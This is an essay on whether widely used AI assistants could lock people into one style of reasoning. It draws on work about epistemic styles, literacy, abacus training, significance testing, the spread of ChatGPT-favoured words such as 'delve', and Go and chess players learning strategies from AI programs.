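# Epistemic lock-in: how a widely used reasoning tool could fix the way people think

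## What it means for a way of reasoning to become locked in

Epistemic lock-in is a state in which one way of forming beliefs is dominant and persists even when there are good reasons to change it, because its dominance has weakened the means of change. ("Epistemic" means related to knowledge and belief.) People have worried about schools and doctrines causing this for centuries. The worry has returned because many people now ask questions of AI assistants, products such as ChatGPT that let them converse with a large language model. If the assistants all reason in the same way, their users might come to reason that way too, and might then find it hard to see its flaws.

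The audience is large enough. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's users at 1.2 billion a week in late September 2026, roughly one person in seven worldwide, and Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave that figure for ChatGPT specifically. By December, more than 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). These are the company's own counts, and a weekly user may have asked only for a recipe. An assistant's habits could reach this many people, but probably far fewer reason with it about anything that matters.

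A large language model is a system trained to predict text. Given the beginning of a passage, the model assigns probabilities to what comes next, and training adjusts its internal numbers to improve these predictions. Developers usually then train it further to answer requests, partly through preference tuning, which steers the model toward answers that human or automated raters prefer. In a common version, a rater compares two answers to the same request, and training makes answers like the preferred one more probable. So if raters prefer tidy layouts that represent every side, the model will tend to produce them, even for questions they don't suit. Many models also write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Some products show this reasoning to users, who then see a worked example of how to think about their question as well as a reply.

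### Epistemic styles

An epistemic style is a stable way of forming beliefs. It consists of the questions a person asks, what she counts as evidence, how she weighs it and when she stops inquiring.

Suppose Marta brings every decision to an assistant: whether to accept a job in another city, whether her father should move in with her or go into a care home, what to do about a colleague who pads his expenses. Each reply lists some options, gives pros and cons for each, and ends with a balanced recommendation. The advice may be excellent, but it always follows the same method. The first question is always what the options are. Only what can be listed as a point for or against counts as evidence. Weighing means setting the points side by side, so the promise she made to her father ten years ago becomes one con of the care home, listed alongside minor points such as parking. Inquiry stops when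 the recommendation has dealt with every item. Marta could have reasoned quite differently, by treating the promise as settling the matter or by having her father to stay for a month before deciding anything.

The term "epistemic style" comes from the philosopher Carolina Flores. *Epistemic Styles* defines it as a way of interacting with evidence that expresses a unified set of "epistemic parameters". These include how much evidence a person wants before she changes her mind, whose word she trusts, how she weighs a theory's simplicity against its fit to the data, and how much importance she places on avoiding error. For example, if people could either gain 101 true beliefs along with 100 false ones or gain no new beliefs, some would take the bundle and others wouldn't.

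Flores uses the notion of a style to explain how two people can start from the same beliefs, see the same evidence and reach different conclusions without either making a mistake. Her example is a gritty person and a defeatist who both begin by thinking that they will probably succeed, and who agree about what success depends on. After one small setback the defeatist gives up the belief, while the gritty person keeps it until the contrary evidence is overwhelming. This is partly because the gritty person needs more evidence to change their mind. But gritty people often also explain bad news away, discount the opinions of those who doubt them and focus on signs of progress. These tendencies occur together, and Flores calls the combination a style.

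People can switch between such packages. The same person handles evidence one way in a philosophy seminar and another way at a bar with friends, and her mood also makes a difference. A style is therefore "stable" if it recurs in the same sort of situation, even if it doesn't last a lifetime or cover everything a person does. So using a style, even daily, doesn't show that someone is locked into it. It would be more worrying if Marta's repertoire shrank and she turned to the list in situations where she once did something else.

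In *"Style" for Historians and Philosophers*, first presented in 1991, the philosopher of science Ian Hacking adopts a list of six styles of reasoning from the historian A. C. Crombie: mathematical postulation, experiment, the building of analogical models, classification, statistics, and explanation by historical development. These methods are public and centuries old. Hacking's central claim is that each style introduces new kinds of objects to discuss, and new kinds of sentences that can be true or false only because the style exists. Before anyone reasoned statistically, a statement about a correlation coefficient could not be right or wrong. He calls styles "self-authenticating" for this reason. People overturn statistical findings all the time, but they do not check whether statistics is the right way to study populations, because there is no higher standard to check it against.

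Scholars disagree about how to count such styles. Sciortino (2023), in *What is a Style of Reasoning?*, complains that Hacking never gave criteria for telling one from another. That seems a little unfair to Hacking, who in his 1991 essay gives a necessary condition (a style must keep introducing novelties of these kinds) and suggests that what makes something a style is having its own techniques of self-stabilization. Marta's lists would almost certainly fail either standard. They introduce no new kind of object, and Hacking excludes even logic from his catalogue because people everywhere draw inferences.

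The two accounts differ in scale and in who judges a style. Flores describes styles that a person can drop within days, and she wants philosophers to assess which are good. On Hacking's account, a style itself sets the standard for being objective about its subject. The idea of lock-in borrows from both. Marta might pick up a style from an assistant on the small scale Flores describes. The fear is that if enough people picked it up, it would gain some of the standing of Hacking's styles, and people would stop seeing it as one way of deciding sensibly and start seeing it as the definition of deciding sensibly.

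### Wording, beliefs, methods and skill

Talk of AI making everyone think alike runs together several effects that can occur separately.

Marta's emails may fill up with "trade-offs" and "that said", but shared wording by itself tells us little about how she decides. She and her neighbour may also share the belief that renting is better than buying but have reached it differently, she by listing considerations and he because his brother lost a house. Conversely, two people who list the same considerations can weigh them differently and reach opposite conclusions. A population could therefore disagree widely and still reason the same way, so a survey of opinions is a poor test for epistemic lock-in.

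The hypothesis is about shared methods, though a person can use a method without having much of a style of reasoning. Hacking mentions investigators who work from statistical "cookbooks", perhaps with a software package, and use statistics without really understanding it. Marta could likewise paste her assistant's list into a letter to her sister without really understanding the reasoning behind it.

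Losing a skill is different from taking up a style, though people confuse the two more often than they should. Without the assistant, someone who has absorbed its style will still list the options with their pros and cons, but someone who has lost the skill of deciding will struggle to decide. An experiment in which former users do worse alone is therefore no evidence that they have taken up the assistant's way of reasoning, and may be evidence against it. Still, one person can take up the style and lose a different skill, and this combination would do the most to keep the style in place. Marta, for example, might have become fluent at making lists but lost the knack of talking a decision through with a cousin who once faced the same one.

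To find out whether Marta now thinks this way unaided, someone would have to give her a kind of decision she has never taken to the assistant and have her make it without the assistant. They should not mention pros and cons, since almost anyone can list them on request. They would watch which question she asks first, what she leaves out as irrelevant, and when she feels finished. They would also need to compare her behaviour with her earlier habits and with those of similar people who never used an assistant, because lists of pros and cons are far older than AI and she may have learned them elsewhere. A second trial some months later would distinguish a lasting carry-over (an effect that remains when the tool is gone) from a brief effect of recent conversations. The most informative trial would use a decision for which a list of pros and cons is plainly the wrong tool. If she notices and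 switches to another method, she has learned a new way of reasoning without losing her others.

### Three tests for lock-in

Even if all of this were true of Marta, it would not make her society locked in. A society is locked in when one style of reasoning is dominant, persists despite good reasons to change it, and persists because it is dominant. This differs from value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes permanent. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) formally defines lock-in more narrowly, as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. Epistemic lock-in need not be irreversible, because a style that lasts two centuries longer than it should does harm even if it is eventually replaced.

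A way of reasoning can be dominant and long-lived without being locked in. Positional numerals, in which the 3 in 35 means thirty because of where it sits, are an example. According to Hacking, Europeans learned them from a book by the ninth-century mathematician al-Khwarizmi, along with a style of reasoning that looked for algorithms where the Greeks had looked for first principles. The numerals are now dominant almost everywhere and nobody is about to give them up, but nobody has a good reason to. Multiplying XLVII by XXXVI, for example, is much harder without converting them first. People can also still compare number systems and change the one they use. Schoolchildren still learn Roman numerals, and when base two suited electronic circuits better than base ten, engineers adopted it and kept the positional principle.

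Methods of arithmetic are easier to compare than most methods of reasoning. If a rival notation gave merchants correct totals in half the time, they could find this out by timing their work, whichever notation they had grown up with. But someone who chooses between two cities never sees how life in the other one would have gone. When a method's results are this hard to observe, its survival is weak evidence that it is good, and equally weak evidence that it is locked in.

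Hacking's idea of self-authentication makes the second test hard to apply. If a style sets the standard of what is reasonable, it is unclear what could count as a good reason to abandon it. There may be no general answer for the great scientific styles. Hacking thinks that at least one old style has died out, the Renaissance habit of reasoning by similitudes that he associates with Paracelsus, but he admits that the concept of style does not help explain why. Smaller styles are easier to judge, because people who reason differently still agree about many outcomes. A list-maker and a promise-keeper can both recognise whether Marta's father is content, whether the money ran out and whether she would do it again.

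Suppose careful studies found that families who begin by talking to others with the same experience make better decisions about ageing parents, by everyone's standards, than families who begin with a list of options. Suppose also that list-making is already dominant, in that most people do it for most decisions and hospitals and employers expect it. In an open society, people would begin to change their practice, though slowly and with many complaints. If they did not, the second test would be met, but only once more ordinary explanations had been ruled out, such as that few people had heard of the studies or that the studies were wrong.

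The third test is why practice did not change. The dominance of list-making would be the cause if families entered the finding in the list as one more consideration, if the hospital's form had boxes only for options and cons, or if hardly anyone under forty had ever made such a decision another way and could show others how. The best evidence would be a comparable region where list-making had never taken over and the same studies did change what people do. Such clean comparisons are rare, and in most real cases the cause will remain open to argument.

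### The links in the hypothesis

Four things would have to happen for AI assistants to cause such a state. First, users like Marta would have to keep using the assistant's style when the assistant is off.

For a way of reasoning to become locked in, many users would also have to adopt it. If each assistant reasoned differently, or adapted closely to each person, people would form many different habits and no single style would dominate. Qiu and colleagues give a reason to expect more uniformity. The recommender systems that choose people's videos and news are tuned to each user, whereas today's language models mostly learn from the preferences of all users together.

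Models and users would also have to reinforce the style in each other. People who have learned to decide by lists write in lists, and developers train later models on what people write. When they rate answers, these people also prefer the kind they have come to expect. Earlier methods became dominant without such a loop, so lock-in does not always require one. Lock-in through AI relies heavily on it, though, because otherwise the style depends on the choices of a few companies, any of which could change how an assistant like Marta's answers with its next release.

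Finally, the style would have to resist replacement. This depends less on the assistants than on whether some people still decide in other ways, whether they can teach those ways, and whether anyone with the power to change a school syllabus or a hospital form is willing to listen to them.

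## Earlier reasoning tools and the habits they left

The idea that people keep a tool's way of reasoning after they stop using it is much older than AI. Scholars have long made this claim about writing, and psychologists have tested it for both writing and the abacus. For statistical tests, the evidence of their effect on users is historical, but those users were scientists, who left a published record of how they thought.

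### Writing

In *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963), the anthropologist Goody and the literary theorist Watt argued that writing, especially the alphabet, changed how people think. Olson's summary of their view in *Language Literacy Mind* is that alphabetic writing helped people to tell myth from history and to develop formal logic. Goody and Watt meant partly to correct earlier writers, who had divided humanity into rational and "prelogical" peoples. As *The Goody Myth* recounts, they began by rejecting that division, and they looked for the difference in the tools people had.

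They argued that writing makes contradictions easier to notice. A listener may never notice that a chief's speech contradicts one the same chief gave last year, but a reader can compare two written statements side by side. In a passage that New Learning Online's *Goody on the Differences between Orality and Literacy* reproduces, Goody writes that this scrutiny favoured scepticism and logic, and that writing also relieved people of the need to memorise whatever they wanted to keep. Older scripts had less effect because few people could master them. Goody writes in *Literacy in Traditional Societies* (1968) that even the simplified cuneiform of Assyria had six hundred or more signs. In *Orality and Literacy* (1982), the literary scholar Walter Ong went further, arguing that writing restructures consciousness and that people in cultures without it think more in terms of familiar situations than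 abstract categories.

Much of the early experimental evidence did not separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling. In the 1960s the psychologist Patricia Greenfield asked Wolof children in Senegal to group pictures that belonged together. Children who went to school switched more often between sorting by colour, shape and use, and could more easily say why the items were alike. Greenfield took this as a sign of abstract thinking, which she linked to written language. But these children had learned many things at school besides reading, any of which could explain the difference.

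In *Literacy without Schooling*, Scribner and Cole (1978) studied the Vai of north-western Liberia, who had invented their own syllabic script about 150 years earlier. Between 20 and 25 percent of the men could read and write it. They learned it outside school, without professional teachers, and it gave them no large body of knowledge that they couldn't have got by word of mouth. Because some Vai had also been to school, Scribner and Cole could examine the effects of literacy separately from those of schooling.

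They began by testing more than 700 adults, using sorting and verbal reasoning tasks like those used to support the large claims. People with more years of schooling did better. People who could read only the Vai script did no better on any measure than people who couldn't read at all.

Next they tested a narrower hypothesis, that literacy makes people better at analysing language itself. They asked people to define words, to separate a thing from its name, to explain what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence, and to reason from a syllogism. Readers of the script did slightly better on some of these tasks, including the grammar task. But a person's score on one task barely predicted her score on another, which would be surprising if all the tasks relied on a single ability.

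After a year of this, Scribner and Cole began building tests from what they saw people do with the script. Literate Vai wrote and received between one and forty letters a month, kept business ledgers, and recorded who had given what at funerals. A good letter opens by telling the reader what is coming. In one example, the writer says he is asking a favour before he explains that he is $40 short for some timber. So the researchers taught people a simple board game and had them explain it, without the board, to someone who had never seen it. Both face to face and in a dictated letter, men who knew the script gave far more of the information a listener needed, and almost always began by saying what sort of game it was.

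Written Vai has no spaces between words and doesn't mark tone, so readers say the syllables aloud in different ways until they hear words. Scribner and Cole got an even more specific result from a listening test, in which they played recordings of slowly spoken sentences and asked people to repeat them. Readers had no advantage when the speaker paused between words, but when he paused between syllables, the advanced readers beat everyone else, including people who had been reading for fewer years.

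These readers had not been randomly assigned to literacy, and men who took the trouble to learn the script may already have been better at explaining things. This is less of a problem for the listening test, because a generally abler group should have done better with words too. Goody and Watt can also fairly reply that the Vai script is not an alphabet, that it served only a few purposes, and that their own claim was about what centuries of writing did to whole societies. But they must then give up the idea that learning to read makes a person start to think abstractly, and policymakers cared about that idea. In 1965 the head of UNESCO had urged more literacy programmes, arguing that deep psychological differences separate oral from literate thought.

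The reasoning tasks matter most for epistemic lock-in because they bear on what a person counts as evidence. To answer a syllogism, she has to reason from the stated premises alone, whatever she knows about the world. Years of reading and writing letters seem not to have changed what people count as evidence. Scribner and Cole suspected that schooling does change it, because pupils get so much practice in treating each problem as an instance of a general class. They also thought that writing might have broader effects where people use it for many different purposes. A Vai farmer used the script for letters and a ledger, while Marta takes every kind of decision to her assistant, so their results are less reassuring about her than they first appear.

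### The mental abacus

Abacus users demonstrably go on using the tool in their heads after it is gone. The Japanese version, the soroban, has a column of beads for each decimal place. Each column has one bead above a crossbar, worth five, and four beads below it, worth one each. A bead counts when it touches the bar.

To add 48 to 27, a user first sets 27 with two lower beads in the tens column, and the upper bead and two lower ones in the ones column. She then adds the 4 tens. Only two lower beads are free in that column, so she brings down the upper bead and takes one lower bead away, since 4 is 5 minus 1. The column now shows 6. Adding 8 to the ones column would overflow it, so she takes away 2 and adds a ten, since 8 is 10 minus 2. The columns now show 7 and 5, so she has reached the answer, 75, without needing to know what 7 plus 8 makes.

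Pupils practise calculating on real abacus beads and then on imagined ones, at first moving their fingers in the air (Petrova, 2026, *Abacus training is linked to better math and memory skills*). Eventually they stop moving their fingers. Some ten-year-olds who calculate this way have won international competitions.

Michael Frank and David Barner wanted to know whether practised abacus users really calculate on a mental image of an abacus. For *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus* (2012), a study of children in India, they gave people a second task to do while calculating, because two tasks disrupt each other if they draw on the same mental resource. Untrained college students calculate much worse if they have to speak at the same time, which suggests that they work partly in words. Practised abacus users calculate almost as well while talking, but an unrelated movement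 task disrupts them much more. They also seem unable to hold more than three or four columns at once, roughly the number of separate objects that people can keep in visual memory. So the training had given them a different way of calculating, as well as making them faster.

Children who become abacus experts may have been unusual from the start, so Barner, Alvarez and colleagues tested the training on ordinary pupils. *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format* (2016) reports their randomized trial of 204 children aged five to seven at a charitable school for low-income families in Vadodara, India. For three years, about half had three hours a week of abacus lessons, and the rest had three extra hours a week of ordinary mathematics.

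The abacus group finished 0.60 standard deviations ahead on the researchers' own arithmetic test and 0.24 ahead on a standard calculation test. By chance, it had also started ahead on two of the four mathematics tests, so the researchers compared how fast the groups improved. The abacus group still did better on both. The researchers still advise caution about the size of the gain until someone repeats the trial.

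Little else improved. The abacus method relies heavily on spatial working memory (the ability to keep locations in mind for a few seconds), but after three years the groups differed on it by only 0.05 standard deviations. They also didn't differ reliably in mentally rotating shapes, comparing quantities of dots, or solving pattern puzzles. Verbal working memory grew faster in the abacus group during the first year, but the children were still mostly using physical beads then, and the lead had shrunk by the end. The trial could have missed small effects, since the margin of error on each comparison was about 0.3 standard deviations. Children who started with better spatial memory gained the most from the abacus, while those with weaker spatial memory did about as well as the control group.

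Other researchers do report broader effects. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2015), in *Abacus Training Affects Math and Task Switching Abilities*, randomly assigned seventy Chinese children to abacus training or none, and found that the training affected how they switched between tasks. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dedifferentiation and Transfer in Executive Function and Math Ability*, report transfer to executive function, the control of attention and action, after five years of training. Among the 441 Chinese pupils tested in the study that Petrova describes, those who had learned the abacus had better attention and short-term memory, mainly in the fourth and fifth grades. The study compared whole classes only once, with no test before training, so the classes may have differed for other reasons.

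The broader gains may need more years than the Indian trial allowed. But they are gains in capacity, and an epistemic style is a way of using one's capacities, so a child could finish abacus lessons with a better memory and the same views about what counts as a good reason.

### Statistical tests

In *From Tools to Theories* (1991), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that psychologists turned the statistical methods they used on their data into theories of how the mind works.

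One of his examples is analysis of variance, a technique that the statistician Ronald Fisher developed for agricultural experiments. If wheat yields differ between plots, it divides the variation into parts associated with the fertiliser and the soil, and a remainder due to chance. In 1967 the social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that ordinary people explain behaviour in much the same way. Suppose Marta's father quarrels with a nurse. Marta asks whether he quarrels with other nurses, whether other patients quarrel with this nurse, and whether it happens at every visit. If he quarrels with nobody else and everyone quarrels with this nurse, Marta blames the nurse. In Kelley's theory she is running an informal analysis of variance, with people, nurses and occasions as the factors.

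Signal detection theory came from another statistical method. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had described testing as a choice between two hypotheses, in which the researcher fixes a cutoff in advance by weighing the two mistakes she could make. In the 1950s psychologists applied this to a listener trying to hear a faint tone in noise. On each trial the listener receives some sensory evidence, x, and reports a tone when

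P(x | tone) / P(x | noise) > c.

The left side is how many times more probable the evidence would be if there were a tone than if there were only noise. The cutoff, c, depends on how common tones are and how bad each kind of mistake is. This explains how someone can report more tones when misses become more serious, even though their hearing hasn't improved. Older theories, on which a sound either crosses a fixed threshold or doesn't, had trouble explaining this.

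Gigerenzer's case rests largely on timing. Before 1950, probability played little part in theories of cognition, and several leading psychologists rejected it outright. The idea that the mind is an intuitive statistician caught on after statistical inference had become routine in psychologists' laboratories. In *How to Explain Behavior?*, Gigerenzer counts computers among the other research tools that became models of the mind.

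This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give. A historian who starts from theories that resemble tools will miss the tools that inspired none. And listening for a faint tone is a decision under uncertainty, so psychologists may have adopted the model because it was right. Kelley's theory gives better grounds for suspicion, because it has the same gap as its source. Analysis of variance starts from a table of results already collected. The theory likewise barely covers how people get their information, though Marta has probably never met the nurse's other patients.

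The same statistical methods also became a fixed routine for deciding what counts as a finding. In the usual version, a researcher calculates the p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as hers if there were no effect (the "null hypothesis"). If p is below 0.05, she calls the result statistically significant. Suppose a coin lands heads 15 times in 20 tosses. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 4 percent of the time, so the result is significant. With 14 heads the figure is about 12 percent and the result isn't significant, though the two results give almost equal reason to suspect the coin. The probability that the coin is biased also depends on how common biased coins are, so the 4 percent doesn't mean that the coin is 96 percent likely to be biased.

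Routine significance testing combines two incompatible theories. Fisher treated a low p-value as evidence against the null hypothesis and didn't require an alternative hypothesis. Neyman and Pearson did require one, and they offered a rule for acting with known error rates instead of a measure of evidence. In *Personal Reflections on Theory and Psychology* (2010), Gigerenzer complains that psychology textbooks hide this disagreement and teach an "incoherent mishmash" of both theories as if it were simply statistics. Elsewhere he has called the result a "null ritual", in which the researcher tests a hypothesis of no effect that nobody believed, uses the 5 percent cutoff regardless of the consequences of error, and often doesn't say what her own hypothesis predicts.

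Critics such as the psychologist Paul Meehl were attacking the practice in the 1960s. In 2015 *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* banned p-values, but few journals followed. The next year the American Statistical Association issued a rare formal statement warning that a p-value doesn't give the probability that a hypothesis is true, and that nobody should base a scientific conclusion only on whether p passes a threshold. A 2019 editorial in one of the association's journals advised researchers to stop saying "statistically significant". Two years later a task force convened by the association's president replied that significance tests, properly used, make conclusions more rigorous.

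Reform has probably changed the practices around significance tests more than the tests themselves. Many journals now ask for effect sizes and confidence intervals. Some accept studies based on their plans, before anyone knows the results, which removes much of the incentive to hunt for a p-value below 0.05. But researchers in psychology and medicine still routinely report p-values.

Significance testing is dominant, and its mechanical use has persisted for more than half a century after good objections were raised. It is less clear whether it has lasted because it is dominant. Students who never hear about rival theories of statistics can't compare them. When they become reviewers, they ask for p-values, and each researcher who supplies them makes it more convenient for the next to do the same, which economists call increasing returns. But critics disagree about what should replace the test,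 and some competent statisticians think it should be used better rather than replaced. Some of its persistence would therefore be expected even if every textbook were excellent.

### What the older tools predict about assistants

If AI assistants resemble these tools, their users should pick up narrow procedures more readily than general styles of thinking. The abacus trial is the best evidence for this, because it randomized the children and found that they improved at arithmetic and little else. Scribner and Cole found the same pattern among the Vai. Even narrow procedures can be hard to learn, though. The Indian children had more than a hundred hours of lessons, and those with weak spatial memory gained nothing extra. Among the Vai, only advanced readers of the script did better on the syllable test. Marta's assistant gives her a finished list without drilling her, and she may learn much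 less from seeing the list than she would from practicing the procedure herself.

A general style of reasoning seems to need the support of a school or some other institution. Among the Vai, schooling was associated with better performance on the sorting and reasoning tasks, but script literacy was not. Textbooks and journals spread the significance test much as university examinations had spread earlier methods. But nobody assigned Vai children to school at random, and Scribner and Cole didn't establish which part of schooling made the difference. If it was practice on many kinds of problems, an assistant could provide that without being an institution. Their account suggests comparing people who use an assistant for only one task, such as writing letters, with people who ask it many kinds of questions. The second group should use more of the assistant's general approach in decisions they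 make alone. If teachers and examiners matter more than variety, the two groups should differ little until schools and employers begin to reward the assistant's way of reasoning.

The evidence is weakest for the prediction that experts will come to see their subject as working like their tool. Gigerenzer's examples make this plausible for psychologists, who study thinking and so could mistake a method of inference for a description of how people think. The examples give no reason to expect it of a botanist who uses the same statistical tests. The resemblance between theory and tool also did not stop psychologists from criticising their statistics, since Meehl published a well-known attack on significance testing in the same year that Kelley published his theory.

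## Words and strategies that people pick up from AI

People learned the abacus and the significance test on purpose, usually from teachers. They also pick up habits without trying, mostly from people they talk to, and AI assistants are the first widely used reasoning tools that hold a conversation. So an assistant might pass on its habits to users who never set out to learn them. There is good evidence that people pick up words from AI assistants, and some evidence that they learn strategies from game-playing programs. It is much less clear whether they also pick up a way of judging evidence.

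### How exposure becomes habit

When two people talk about the same object, they usually settle on one name for it. If Marta's sister says "mug", Marta will probably say "mug" too, even if she normally says "cup". *Long-term Measurements* (2026) describes a popular account in which speakers and listeners keep revising their guesses about what the other person knows, believes and means by particular words, and choose their own words to suit. People seem to bring similar assumptions to a conversation with a chatbot. But this imitation could end with the conversation, and Marta might go back to "cup" as soon as her sister leaves.

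Entrenchment could make the change last. Each time a person hears or says a word, its trace in her long-term memory gets stronger, and the word becomes more likely to come to mind first when she next needs one like it. Speakers have a fraction of a second to choose, so they tend to say whatever comes first. They rarely notice this or remember where they got the word. Linguists developed this idea to explain vocabulary and grammar. The lock-in hypothesis depends on it applying to procedures as well, so that after fifty of the assistant's lists, Marta first thinks of listing the options when she has a decision to make. Whether it does is a guess, though the abacus pupils show that people can practise a procedure until it becomes automatic.

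People prefer to copy someone who has been right before, whom others respect, or who is an expert on the subject. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, suspect that this selectivity works less well with chatbots. An assistant answers questions about tax law and about grief in the same fluent voice, so a user has few cues about which answers to trust. The user may copy the assistant's wording just because it sounds educated.

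### The rise and fall of "delve"

The 2026 version of their paper tests whether words that ChatGPT uses unusually often have entered ordinary speech. Speech is a better test than writing of whether people have picked up these words, because an author can paste "delve" into an article without ever having used the word herself. In unscripted conversation, speakers have to draw on their own vocabulary.

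To find ChatGPT's favourites, the researchers took texts that people had written before its release and had OpenAI's models polish them. For each word, they compared the share of edited documents that contained it, p(GPT), with the share of originals that did, p(human):

score = ln[p(GPT) / (1 − p(GPT))] − ln[p(human) / (1 − p(human))].

A score of zero means the editing made no difference. "Delve" scored above 4 on scientific abstracts, so the odds of finding it were more than fifty times higher in the edited versions.

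They then collected 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes, published between 2017 and April 2026. Software removed episodes without at least two speakers taking turns. A second program, which the researchers had trained on people's ratings of how spontaneous a recording sounded, removed episodes that seemed scripted. This left 824,634 episodes, about 737,000 hours of talk.

"Delve" might have become more common anyway, so Yakura and colleagues estimated how often podcasters would have said it if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. They used the synthetic control method, which economists have applied to cases such as California's tobacco-control programme. The economists compared California's smoking rate with a weighted average of other states' rates that had followed it before the programme began. Yakura and colleagues built a synthetic "delve" from other words whose combined frequency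 had followed that of the real one for six years before the release. They left out its closest synonyms, since "explore" might become rarer just because people were saying "delve" instead, and words that ChatGPT strongly favours or avoids. Their estimate of ChatGPT's effect is the gap that opened between the real and the synthetic "delve" after November 2022.

In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44 percent more common than its synthetic counterpart between 13 and 18 months after the release, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 22 to 63 percent. As a check, the researchers ran the same procedure on 100 other words, and none departed as sharply from its synthetic counterpart. The estimates for education and business podcasts were a little over 30 percent, though the education estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. A sample covering all subjects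 showed little change, and the expected rise in sports podcasts did not appear. This is roughly what one would expect if the word spread from places where people read a lot of AI-edited text.

Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts after its release, 13 of them clearly. Only two clearly became less common. When the researchers repeated the analysis using various earlier dates as the release date, they found no such rise in the favoured words.

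But the podcast recordings don't identify who had used ChatGPT. A host might have picked up "delve" from an AI-edited article, or from a colleague who had read one, so the podcasts alone can't show that talking to a chatbot changes how a person speaks. The route hardly matters to whether a habit spreads through a population, and indirect routes may even make it spread faster.

The gap peaked around the middle of 2024 and then reversed. In the last six months of the data, "delve" was 15 percent below its synthetic counterpart in science and technology podcasts, 30 percent below in business podcasts and 35 percent below in the sample covering all subjects. Around the time of the reversal, people began to discuss "delve" publicly as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. (GPT-5 uses it slightly less than people do.) Less exposure could explain a return to the old level,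 but a fall well below it looks more like avoidance by speakers who didn't want to sound like a chatbot.

Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed high, perhaps because these words attracted less ridicule than "delve". If so, people can drop a habit once someone points it out, and the habits to worry about are those nobody has noticed. Marta is more likely to catch herself saying "delve" than to notice that she always starts by asking what the options are.

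### Mugs and cups

Yakura and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment, with their predictions recorded in advance, to test whether a chatbot could directly change people's vocabulary. Each of the 496 participants played a picture game with a chatbot. The chatbot described one of six images, and the participant picked the image she thought it meant. After learning the answer, she described the correct image aloud. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to use only one word from each of nine pairs, such as "mug" and "cup" or "fix" and "repair", and they randomly varied which one. Each of the chosen words came up four times over twelve rounds.

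During the game, participants used the chatbot's word 61 percent of the time and the alternative 17 percent. After three minutes of arithmetic and visual puzzles, they described new images, without the chatbot, to an imagined future player. They still used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. When asked which of the two words they preferred, they picked the chatbot's 63 percent of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

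The word each person heard was chosen at random, so the chatbot's choice must have caused the difference. The researchers interpret the difference as entrenchment, but three minutes is a very short delay. People recall any word more easily for a while after hearing it, and these participants had also practised saying the words aloud. They may also have treated the words as the vocabulary of the game, since the final task was another round of describing pictures for a partner. Phoning them the next day to talk about their kitchens would have been more informative. Yakura and colleagues accept that they captured only an early signal.

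The podcasts cover a much longer period, but their speakers could keep coming across ChatGPT's words throughout it. Together, the speech study and the experiment make it very likely that people pick up words from AI, but they don't show how long people keep using a word after they stop hearing it.

The effect in the experiment was about as large as the effects other researchers have found in conversations between people, so people probably pick up no more from a chatbot than from a friend. But Marta's friends all talk differently, whereas hundreds of millions of people talk to the same handful of models.

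### Strategies from Go and chess programs

Strategies matter more than words for epistemic lock-in, because they affect which possibilities people consider and which they reject. The best records of people learning strategies from AI come from board games.

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Within about a year, professionals could study with other programs that played better than any human. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined how professionals' play changed, using 5.8 million moves from games between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, one of the strong programs, to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move KataGo would have chosen. If a player's move gave her a 52 percent chance and KataGo's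 would have given her 55 percent, her move scored 100 minus 3, or 97.

Average scores had barely changed in 66 years, but they rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also took fewer moves to reach a sequence absent from all earlier recorded games. These new moves had also become better. Before the programs arrived, a new move scored about 0.6 points worse than a familiar one on average, but afterwards the difference was less than 0.1.

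Players could have achieved some of this improvement by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues tested for this in several ways. Moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60 percent of the total, showed a similar improvement. So did moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game has reached a position that nobody could have memorised. Moves that players made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's line also improved. Professionals therefore probably learned something more general than a set of moves, although nobody could compare them with professionals who had no access to the programs.

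The rise in novelty is also mildly reassuring about homogenization. Shin and colleagues compared each game with all earlier ones, including recent ones, so if everyone had copied the same few openings from the programs, games would have matched earlier ones for more moves. But the measure treats the same moves in a different order as new, so it could miss some convergence. It also can't show whether players began to think about positions differently, and Shin and colleagues leave open how styles of decision-making changed.

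Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach people ideas directly from AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal representations for concepts that appeared in its games but seemed to be missing from human games. They kept the concepts that another program could learn from examples and turned them into puzzles for four grandmasters. Each grandmaster tried to solve a set of puzzles alone, then studied AlphaZero's answers and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

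In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first put it on a more exposed square, where a pawn could attack it, and retreated to the natural square after the pawn advanced. This takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the defence of the enemy king. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's plans in the first four puzzles on this concept and two in the next four.

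All four grandmasters improved, with scores rising from 0 to 42 percent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42, and 38 to 44. Each round had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the smallest gain amounts to a single puzzle. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers, so the gains may reflect an easier second set. Even so, in the final round the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. Schut and colleagues suggest that the players had learned the idea but still preferred strategies they already knew. An epistemic style depends on the methods people use to reach their conclusions, so learning a new method is not enough to change it.

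### Strategies that outlive the machine

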